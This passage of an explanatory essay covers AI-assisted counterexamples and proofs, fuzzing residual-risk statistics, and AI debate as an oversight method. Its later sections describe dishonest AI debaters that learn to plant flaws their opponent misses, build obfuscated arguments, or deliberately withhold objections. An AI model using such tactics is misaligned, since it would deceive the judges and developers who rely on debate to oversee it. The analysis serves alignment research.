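Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2) the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos and colleagues also checked the example in an Isabelle entry dated 20 July.

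How the search succeeded is less clear, because Alpöge and Mathew did not publish their conversation with the model. An online commenter, j2kun, passed on a suggestion that the search started from a 1999 example by the mathematician Vitushkin that used fractions of polynomials. One reply pointed out that, without the conversation, nobody could tell whether the model had used that example or the mathematicians had supplied it.

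The best public account of the search is a reconstruction. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a programmer describes how to prompt the model to find the counterexample again, and attributes success mostly to choosing the right place to look:

- The search should use three dimensions, since two probably leave too little room.
- It should look for a map that sends three inputs to each typical output, because an older result rules out maps that send two.
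- It should avoid the standard simplified forms of the problem. These lower the degree of the polynomials by adding dimensions, which can turn a simple counterexample into a complicated one.

This advice comes from someone who says they are not a mathematician and who knew the answer, but it fits what happened next. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that other mathematicians found an infinite family of counterexamples and a geometric explanation within four days of the announcement. Gao extended the construction to every higher dimension. In September, Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

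Mathematicians therefore missed, for 87 years, a refutation that fits on three lines. It was short enough to write down and easy enough to check, so the difficulty was almost entirely in finding it. The two-dimensional case was still open in August 2026, and we can't infer much from the lack of a known counterexample there.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly any faster than n. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so the refutation had to describe infinitely many arrangements at once, and testing them one by one would never have settled the conjecture.

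### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Proof can also cover far more inputs than any fuzzer could run. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published proofs about 123 libraries that Google fuzzes through OSS-Fuzz. The project turned 239 of the libraries' existing harnesses into theorems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

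The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover all of them because its argument applies to an arbitrary input. For example, to prove that a loop never writes past the end of a 504-byte buffer, it is enough to show that at most 504 bytes have been written when the loop starts, and that if this is true before a step, it is still true afterwards. The limit then holds after any number of steps, whatever the input contains.

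When the code has a bug, the proof fails at the step where the code goes wrong. In the faulty firmware loop from EDK II, a 100-byte piece after the first 500 bytes brings the total written to 596, which exceeds the limit of 504. The failed step nearly describes an error message that would trigger the bug, and no one had to guess in advance that long messages were dangerous.

Claude used this method to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

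Researchers could compare the two methods by planting flaws and counting how many each method finds. Suppose random testing missed five of seven planted flaws and proof missed none. With only seven flaws, random testing would miss five or more about 23% of the time even if it really found half of such bugs. The result for proof would depend less on luck, because a bug that breaks the property in the theorem makes the theorem false, so no valid proof of it exists.

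A failed proof doesn't always mean there is a bug, because the code may be correct and the model may not have found the right argument. Anthropic published theorems about some programs that it could not prove. These theorems may be true or false, like a conjecture on which a prover has run out of time. The completed proofs are also very long. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines in total, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

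Other projects have found bugs while writing proofs. In Andrews and Zhang (2026), *Formalizing CPython*, AI agents translated parts of the main Python interpreter into the proof language Lean, covering about 16% of its code, and produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Andrews and Zhang argue that writing a proof requires stating exactly what a function does in odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary that is being searched. Category Labs found a flaw in the design of a blockchain's rules for account balances before anyone had written the code.

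### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the system that its theorem describes. The Anthropic theorems apply to programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware or code that the harnesses don't reach. If a harness never checks a signature, for example, its theorem doesn't cover signature checking.

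lean-zip, a program for compressing files, is a good test of what verification achieves. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean together with proofs that it works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when an AI agent attacked a copy without its theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran it over 105 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

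They did find two bugs outside it. The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. It didn't check the file size stated in an archive, so a 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The second was the memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but its arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read n bytes into them.

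One of lean-zip's main theorems is also weaker than it may seem. It states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original, but a program that returned its input unchanged at both steps would satisfy that too. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor could never have produced, which is what an attacker would send.

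Tests of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, gave a similar result. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in the unverified part that first reads the program. This is strong evidence for verification, because the same method was able to find bugs elsewhere in the compiler.

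Announcements can make the two hard to tell apart. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. The following May, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* exactly which parts the verification had covered. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but complains that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified".

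Testing can help find mistakes in the description that a proof relies on. Andrews and Zhang's agents ran each Lean copy on tens of thousands of inputs and compared it with real Python before trying to prove anything about it. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The researchers compared this interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

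### What a debater with limited time keeps

Irving and colleagues' result that honesty wins under optimal play resembles refutational completeness, because both guarantee that a searcher with unlimited resources can find a refutation. Debate is easier than first-order logic in one way, since a fixed number of turns and a limit on the length of each statement leave only finitely many replies to try. But this helps very little in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 words, which is too many for a debater to try, just as the long refutation of the pigeon problem is too long for a computer to write out.

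A limited search doesn't weaken a refutation that a debater finds. The Jacobian counterexample would be just as good if the model had found it by luck. In debate, this depends on whether the judge can check the refutation, which is often harder than checking arithmetic.

The opponent's silence is much weaker evidence. A debater that has no more objections is more like a prover that has thrown away many clauses and given up than one whose search has saturated. A judge could ask for something closer to a countermodel search, which is complete within stated limits. If the opponent reports that it has examined all 190 pairs of steps in a 20-step argument and found no conflict, the judge can check a sample of them. This would not rule out conflicts among groups of three steps, and it is less clear what counts as examining an argument than what counts as examining a multiplication table.

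The rules of the debate also affect which refutations the opponent can make. Take the argument that the town's reserve can pay for its disasters. An opponent that may only dispute numbered steps has nothing to attack, because each step is true. If it may also introduce a new quantity, such as the total cost of one year's disasters, it can refute the argument in one sentence. Debate designers should let opponents define new quantities, although the judge then has to check that each definition is fair.

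The judge could also ask the debater who makes the claim to prove it. In the town's case, a proof would have to show that the reserve can pay for each disaster in turn. A $700,000 flood would leave only $300,000 of the $1 million, and a wildfire could cost $600,000, so the proof fails. The failed proof exposes the flaw even if the opponent never thought of it. But honest debaters will fail to prove many true claims, just as Claude failed to verify some of the programs it tried. If the judge treated every failed proof as a refutation, debaters would learn to avoid any claim they couldn't prove, including most of the claims people would want debated.

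## Residual risk: estimating what a search has not found

When a search has produced neither a counterexample nor a proof, testers can still estimate how likely it is to find something if it continues. According to the research roadmap *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), people who use fuzzers want to know what assurance they get from a run that finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop. Statistics can partly answer this by putting an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next test input reveals a new bug, but can't give the probability that the program has no bugs.

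### What a clean record implies

Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs without a crash, choosing each one independently and with the same probabilities. If each input has a chance p of causing a crash, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. To find the largest p for which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

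Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in 100 million takes 300 million clean runs, or a little over eight hours at 10,000 runs a second.

This limit applies only to failures the oracle can detect and to the inputs the fuzzer tends to generate. When Claessen and Hughes' sorted-list function passed 100 tests, the limit on its failure rate was 3%. But in a similar run, only 19 of the lists had more than one element. For a fault that affects only those lists, only those 19 tests count, and the limit on the failure rate for such lists is about 15%.

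The runs must also be independent, and the five million runs of FFmpeg's faulty line probably were not.

Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that testers can't have any confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities, however long a fuzzer runs without finding one. This is compatible with the 3/n rule. If a program crashes on exactly one of its 2⁶⁴ inputs, it will almost certainly pass 300 million random tests. The tester could correctly conclude that crashes are extremely rare under random testing, but the program would still have a bug.

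### Bugs as undiscovered species

Suppose two fuzzers have each run a million inputs without a crash. One still reaches new code every few seconds, and the other has reached none for days. The 3/n rule gives the same limit for both, although the first search seems much less complete.

Böhme's STADS framework borrows methods from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has not found. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many of the rare species. If many species in the sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the ecologist hasn't caught. Böhme treats each test input as a captured insect and the code that the input runs as its species. His central hypothesis is that the rare behaviour a fuzzer has found indicates how much it hasn't found.

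Unlike an insect, an input can belong to thousands of species at once, because it may run thousands of branches. After n inputs, testers therefore distinguish three quantities:

- Residual risk, r(n), is the probability that the next input reveals a new bug.
- Discovery probability, m(n), is the probability that the next input shows anything new, whether coverage or a bug.
- Coverage rate, U(n), is the average number of new things that the next input shows.

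These always satisfy

r(n) ≤ m(n) ≤ U(n).

Any input that reveals a new bug also counts towards the discovery probability, because the bug is itself a discovery. An input that reveals 50 new things counts once towards the discovery probability but 50 times towards the coverage rate. For example, suppose one input in 100 reaches new code, each of these inputs runs 50 new branches, and one in 1,000 of these inputs also triggers a new bug. Then r is one in 100,000, m is one in 100, and U is about 0.5.

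Böhme's 2018 paper calls U the "discovery probability". In its experiments, each input belongs to only one species, such as the complete path it takes through the program, so m and U are equal.

In practice, testers who have found no bugs can count only coverage, which weakens the guarantee. In the bill-splitting program, two tests covered every branch, so the chance of covering a new branch was zero. But if Ann and Ben each leave half the time, independently, a quarter of all inputs crash the program. A low discovery probability is reassuring only about bugs that an input can't trigger without adding coverage.

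### Counting what appeared only once

The standard way to estimate the coverage rate comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book links it to their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, where they needed to estimate the probability of events they had never observed.

The idea is to treat each past input as if it were the next one. Take one of the n inputs away and ask how many new branches it would have added to the rest. The answer is the number of branches that only this input ran. Now do the same for every other input. A branch that appeared exactly once counts once in the total, and a branch that appeared more often never counts, because some other input also ran it. So the average number of new branches per input is

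U ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of branches seen exactly once. If a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs and five branches have appeared once, the next input should add about 0.005 new branches on average. The estimate tends to be slightly high, since a search with one input fewer leaves slightly more to discover.

For a fuzzer whose probabilities never change, the 3/n rule often gives a tighter limit on the probability of a crash than the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, because f₁ is usually larger than three. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the search is still finding new behaviour.

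### One run that raised the estimate to 10.21

Branches don't appear independently, since a program has to run some code before it can reach the rest. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the problem this causes with an imaginary program in which most runs take a short route through 20 to 30 pieces of code and a few take a long route through about 1,000.

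| Runs so far | Pieces of code seen once | Runs containing a once-seen piece | Once-seen pieces per run | Share of runs containing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

When the fuzzer first takes the long route, on run 100, the Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21. That could be a reasonable average number of new pieces per run, because an occasional long run could add hundreds at once. But testers use the estimate as an upper limit on the discovery probability, which can't exceed 1.

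Lee and Böhme instead use the fraction of runs that contain at least one piece seen in no other run. The argument for Good-Turing works here too. If we take a run away and treat it as the next one, it shows something new exactly when it contains a piece that no other run contains. The long run then counts once, however many new pieces it brings, so the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03 and can never exceed 1.

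The statisticians Ma and Chao devised this way of counting for a form of Chinese poetry in which many characters tend to occur together in a line. A fuzzer may make thousands of runs a second, so Lee and Böhme had to avoid storing the coverage of every run when they applied the method to fuzzing. Their program stores only the pieces seen in a single run, grouped by that run. When a later run reaches one of these pieces, the program removes it from its group. The count is the number of groups that still have members.

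### How accurate the estimates are

Lee and Böhme tested both estimates on eight real programs from FuzzBench, a standard set for comparing fuzzers, with coverage guidance switched off. To find the true discovery probability at any point, they ran the same number of inputs again and counted how many showed something new.

In one 24-hour fuzzing run on FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, 425 pieces of code had been reached only once, by a total of 59 inputs. In the next batch of the same size, 58 inputs reached new code. The new method's estimate was almost exactly right, while Good-Turing's was about seven times too high. The two methods differed less on programs where each input covers little code. In a run on the image library libpng, six pieces of code had been reached only once, each by a different input, and three inputs in the next batch reached new code. Across the eight programs,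 the new method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

A better estimate can save hours of fuzzing. Suppose a tester wants to stop fuzzing the database SQLite when the discovery probability falls to one in 1,000. On average, the actual probability fell to that level after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached it after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after nearly six hours. Both estimates did badly on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, where discoveries were extremely rare. The actual probability reached the target within two minutes, but the new estimate took over nine hours to reach it.

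These tests concern new code, and most new code doesn't contain a bug that the input will trigger. Lee and Böhme also examined four programs with bugs that a blind fuzzer could find within a day. On average, the new estimate was about 40 to 350 times higher than the actual chance of finding a new bug, depending on the program, and the Good-Turing estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times higher. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, although it could make a tester continue for far too long. But Lee and Böhme chose these programs because a fuzzer could find their bugs, so the results are weak evidence about bugs like the one in FFmpeg, which a fuzzer would almost never trigger.

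### Adaptive bias

So far we have assumed that the fuzzer's probabilities stay fixed. A guided fuzzer changes them every time it saves an input, and the resulting error in a statistical estimate is called adaptive bias.

An eight-byte magic number shows how the error arises. A guided fuzzer that finds one byte at a time needs about 256 tries for each. By the time it finds the seventh byte, it has made about 1,792 tries, and only the newest piece of code has appeared exactly once. Good-Turing therefore puts the chance of another discovery at one in 1,792. But the fuzzer has saved the input with seven correct bytes, so its next try has a one in 256 chance of completing the number. The estimate is seven times too low because most of the data come from before the fuzzer could find the last byte.

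In 2018 Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well even for the guided fuzzer AFL. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators made for blind fuzzing substantially understate the risk that remains after guided fuzzing. An engineer who stops when such an estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

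They proposed two kinds of correction, which Liyanage (2021) also describes in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*. A reset estimator ignores everything that happened before the fuzzer saved its last few inputs. A mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for the variants of each saved input, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. Liyanage reports that the mean local version of Good-Turing almost never gave too low an estimate.

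Lee and Böhme later tested both corrections on guided runs of their eight programs. The reset estimator was typically too low by a factor of about 2,600, and by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The mean local estimator was typically too high by a factor of about 70. Counting runs instead of pieces of code reduced that factor to about 33, but it ranged from roughly 2 for SQLite to almost 700 for jsoncpp, a library for reading data files. One common cause of the overestimates is that the estimator gives a newly saved input a 50% chance of leading to something new until the fuzzer has tried it.

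A cautious tester should prefer the mean local estimator, because an estimate that is 2,600 times too low could lead to a dangerous decision. But if the estimate is hundreds of times too high, the tester may never get one low enough to justify stopping.

### Predicting what a longer run would find

Testers may also want to know how much they would gain by letting a fuzzer run for another week. Liyanage and colleagues predict the coverage rate of a guided run from its earlier stretches. They shuffle the order of the inputs within each stretch, which imitates a blind search with fixed probabilities, and then estimate the stretch's coverage rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the estimates fall close to a straight line, which they extend to predict later rates. For example, if the rate fell from eight new branches an hour on day one to four on day two, the line would predict two on day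 four.

They tested this on five programs, with 30 runs per program, each lasting a week. For four of the five, the error was at most a tenth that of a standard method from ecology, and the advantage was clearest for long-range predictions.

Any such method can probably predict only so far ahead. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that rare bugs don't affect the data until the fuzzer has run long enough to start finding them. Suppose a program has 20 bugs that each appear once in a million inputs and five that each appear once in a trillion. After a billion inputs, the fuzzer will almost certainly have found all of the first 20, but there is only about a 0.5% chance that it will have found any of the other five. The curve of bugs found will have been flat for a long time, and someone extending it would conclude that the program had 20 bugs.

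A related problem is estimating how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. One proposed rule is to wait until the number of branches seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. According to the proposal, guidance by then makes so little difference that adaptive bias is negligible, and there are no more unseen branches than branches seen exactly once.

The rule has a proof for the case where all branches are equally likely. With 1,000 such branches, the number seen once equals the number seen twice after about 2,000 inputs, when each is about 271 and about 135 branches remain unseen. But if the program also has 100 branches that each have a one in a trillion chance of being reached by a given input, then after 10,000 inputs hardly any branch will have been seen exactly once, while the 100 rare branches will almost certainly still be unseen. Supporters of the rule accept that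 such programs can exist but hope they are uncommon.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues plan to test this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, a registered report for a February 2026 workshop. A registered report presents a study's design before the researchers run it, so the paper contains no results on whether the rule works. They plan to run the fuzzer AFL++ with and without guidance, 30 times per program for at least a week, and check whether the two kinds of run give matching estimates when the counts become equal. Because two estimates could agree and both be wrong, they also plan to generate ten artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code a fuzzer can reach.

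### What the next bug costs

Adding computers helps much more with finding the same bugs faster than with finding new ones. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs, which took over four years of processor time in total. In one comparison, 166 runs found a crash within about six hours on one machine, and 512 machines would have taken less than a minute. But finding additional bugs in the same amount of time required exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new bug.

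This pattern arises when some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose a program has bugs that appear once in 1,000 inputs, once in 10,000, once in 100,000 and so on, and that one machine runs 1,000 inputs an hour. It will typically find the most common bug in about an hour. Ten machines will typically find that bug in about six minutes, but in an hour they will typically find only one more. Finding a third bug within the hour takes about 100 machines, and a fourth takes about 1,000.

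Böhme and Falk give the example of Google finding no new bugs in a month on 25,000 machines, then finding five critical ones by using 100 times as many. Once Google had fixed those five, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. This steep increase helps defenders who search thoroughly before an attacker does, but it also makes the last few bugs hard for anyone to reach by adding machines.

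The results for hundreds of machines were calculated by dividing the times recorded on single machines by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines cooperate perfectly. A real search would probably need more machines or more time. Some programs also departed from the pattern. For Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the data implied that 64 machines would cover no more code in 45 minutes than eight would, which is equivalent to one machine reaching no new code from hour 6 to hour 48. For the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster, so a tester can't assume that a slow search will stay slow.

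The exponential growth in search effort also applies only while the search method stays the same. A searcher that chooses inputs differently, such as a language model that can read the code, may often trigger a bug that one fuzzer triggers once in a trillion inputs.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

In 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues applied Good and Turing's reasoning to language models. They used the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data to estimate how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model trained only on that data to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

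Also in 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues studied a problem similar to residual risk. A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests before release, but users may send it billions. A harmful response that never appeared in testing could therefore appear often in use. For each test request, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would give the harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. They then examined how the highest probability in a batch grew with batch size.

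Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about one in 1,000. This forecast uses extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods higher than any on record. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested, for behaviours including giving help with dangerous chemicals.

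This method uses information that a fuzzer usually lacks. An input to a program normally either causes a crash or doesn't, and a tester who sees no crash can't tell how close the input came to causing one. A language model's response to a request is partly random, so researchers can measure the probability of a particular response, even when that response is unlikely, and see it rise from one request to another.

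Wu and Hilton took a different approach in 2024, studying how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. One of their methods searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the search. If the search tries a certain kind of input 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each success with that kind of input counts for a thousandth. On small language models, this gave better estimates than ordinary sampling. The correction requires knowing how much the search changed the probabilities, which someone running a guided fuzzer generally doesn't know.

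Both approaches could help estimate how often a debater fails to refute a false argument. Developers would need arguments they knew to be false, and the estimates would hold only for arguments from a similar source. A dishonest debater would have a reason to avoid such arguments.

### Two hundred critiques of one argument

Good-Turing and the method of counting runs need only a list of what the searcher has produced, so developers could apply them directly to a debater. Suppose developers ask a debater for 200 independent critiques of the argument that the town can afford its disasters. They group objections that make the same point and find five that appear in only one critique each. One critique contains three of these, and two others contain one each.

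Good-Turing gives 5/200, or 2.5%, if we count objections, and 3/200, or 1.5%, if we count critiques. The lower figure is the better estimate of the chance that the next critique raises something new, because the three objections that appeared in the same critique are evidence of only one discovery. With so few critiques, the true chance could easily be half or double that estimate.

If none of the 200 critiques refuted the argument, the 3/n rule also gives 1.5%, as an upper limit on the chance that the next one will. The match is a coincidence, because the earlier figure is an estimate of how often the debater will raise any new objection, including bad ones.

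None of these figures measures the chance that the argument is sound. If this debater always considers one disaster at a time, it will never refute the argument, even though the argument is wrong. Another debater might refute it in its first critique. A debater that deliberately held back the objection would produce equally reassuring figures. Developers should report the estimates as applying only to one debater with one set of instructions. Comparing what two different debaters find can better show what each one misses.

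A low discovery probability can also mislead developers about a single debate. Suppose ten of the 200 critiques do contain the refutation. Because it has appeared many times, it doesn't raise either estimate. The developers may correctly conclude that the 200 critiques have found nearly everything this debater can find, but a judge who reads only one critique has a 95% chance of not seeing the refutation.

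The figures also depend on how the developers group objections, a choice that doesn't arise when a fuzzer counts branches. "A flood could cost more than $700,000" and "the flood estimate is too low" make the same point in different words. If the developers counted every wording separately, almost every critique would contain something new, and the estimate would be close to 100%. If they put all objections about money in one group, the objection that refutes the argument could be counted in a group they had already seen many times, and the estimate would be too low. The developers should set the grouping rules before they see the critiques, and check how much the estimate changes under other reasonable rules.

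Debaters are easier to study than guided fuzzers in one way, because developers can stop training and sample as many new critiques from the fixed model as their compute allows. As long as no critique draws on earlier ones, the probabilities stay fixed and the simple estimates apply. Critiques collected during training would suffer from adaptive bias, because training changes a debater's probabilities, just as saving an input changes a fuzzer's. Developers would have to repeat the sampling after further training.

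If objections vary in rarity as much as bugs do, asking the same debater for 2,000 critiques instead of 200 would add only about as many new objections as asking for 200 instead of 20.

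## Flaws that an opponent chooses or hides

Most bugs are accidents. The programmer who used 65,535 as a marker in FFmpeg wasn't trying to get past a fuzzer, and the bug didn't become harder to find when Google added more processors. A dishonest debater, however, earns reward whenever its opponent misses a flaw in its argument, so training pushes it towards the flaws that this opponent is worst at finding. This is the most important difference between debate and ordinary software testing, although programmers can also write software to resist fuzzing.

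### How selection can defeat a good searcher

Suppose developers test a debater on randomly chosen false arguments, and it finds the flaw in 99% of them. The other 1% contain a kind of flaw that it never notices. A dishonest opponent then writes 1,000 false arguments, tests each on a copy of the debater, and keeps those whose flaws the copy misses. It can expect to find about ten, and the debater will miss the flaws in those too. The chance of finding none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The same debater's success rate therefore falls from 99% on random arguments to almost zero on arguments the opponent chooses.

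The dishonest debater doesn't have to plan this. Suppose 1% of its arguments contain the hard kind of flaw at first, and each round of training doubles the odds of that kind because only those arguments win. After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, so about 91% of its arguments contain the hard kind of flaw, and the opponent catches only the other 9%.

Selection has this effect only if some flaws are consistently harder for the opponent to find than others. If the opponent had an independent 99% chance of finding any flaw each time it looked, a flawed argument that survived one attempt would still fail 99% of the time on the next. Training the opponent alongside the dishonest debater also helps, because the opponent can learn to find the hard flaws. But the dishonest debater can then switch to another kind of flaw, so the success rate that developers measured on earlier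 arguments may no longer apply.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can also build an argument with a flaw that even it can't find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it with feasible effort.

Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be too hard for the judges to answer alone. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano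 could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied.

Judges couldn't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones were often long too. One honest argument had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out, and many of them could each have undermined it if wrong. A dishonest opponent could object that there was probably a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent would object to an obfuscated argument.

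A debater can know that an argument is flawed without knowing where the flaw is. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be far beyond either debater's means. If Alice claims that the number is prime, she can divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. The honest debater in the physics debates had no such explanation.

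They also show how to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She picks a statement that neither debater knows to be true or false, such as that the steel came from a certain factory, and makes two claims:

1. The steel came from that factory.
2. If the steel came from that factory, the bridge is safe.

Together, the two claims imply that the bridge is safe. Since it isn't, exactly one of them is false. If the steel did come from the factory, claim 2 is false. If it didn't, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 counts as true because its condition isn't met. A variation on the trick splits each claim into two more, again leaving exactly one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and Alice doesn't need to know which.

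In general, if a conclusion rests on q steps, one of them is wrong, and the opponent has no idea which, then each step the opponent checks has a 1/q chance of being the wrong one. With 1,024 steps, the opponent has to check 512 to have an even chance of finding it. The difficulty is finding the false step, since the refutation would be only one sentence long. This differs from the pigeon example, where the proof was long, and from exploration hacking, where the opponent holds back. Making the debaters equally strong doesn't help, because Alice can't find the false step any more than Bob can.

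It is unclear how often this would happen between AI debaters. In a 2025 discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that her method might not work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments on supervising AI had been too weak to detect the problem, so it isn't very reassuring that they didn't find it.

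Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw if there were one. Such a check could work because the argument is short, or because its conclusion would still be correct unless many steps were wrong.

### Writing out every step

One response is to make the steps of an argument simple enough that the opponent can check all of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole chain of reasoning, the other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In a debate about whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, Alice might explain why she included or excluded each study, and Bob might dispute one exclusion. Honest debaters need only slightly more computation than it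 takes to solve the problem, and they can beat even a liar with unlimited computing power. But the method assumes that people could check the whole chain if they had enough time, that the chain is short enough for Alice to write out, and that both debaters can accurately predict the judge's verdict on any step.

The length of the chain is probably the biggest obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this work, points out that an AI may use shortcuts that people can't check directly. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that an AI can follow, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. Alice could write far less by giving only the first 1,000 steps and then explaining the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But Bob then has to know which step to dispute, so Alice can use an obfuscated argument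 again.

The judge's time matters much less than Bob's ability to find the error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a calculation has about a million (2²⁰) operations, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down every result and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means and three more to check it, but these 23 bits don't help if Bob can't find the error.

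### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the sub-claim she picked until they reach one the judge can settle. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimates are and whether she named the right direction. Suppose one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little.

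Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) prove in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that Alice gains nothing on average by lying under these rules, provided Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice and use somewhat more computation. An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each question, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on the strategy Alice has chosen. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the way an earlier version defined stability.

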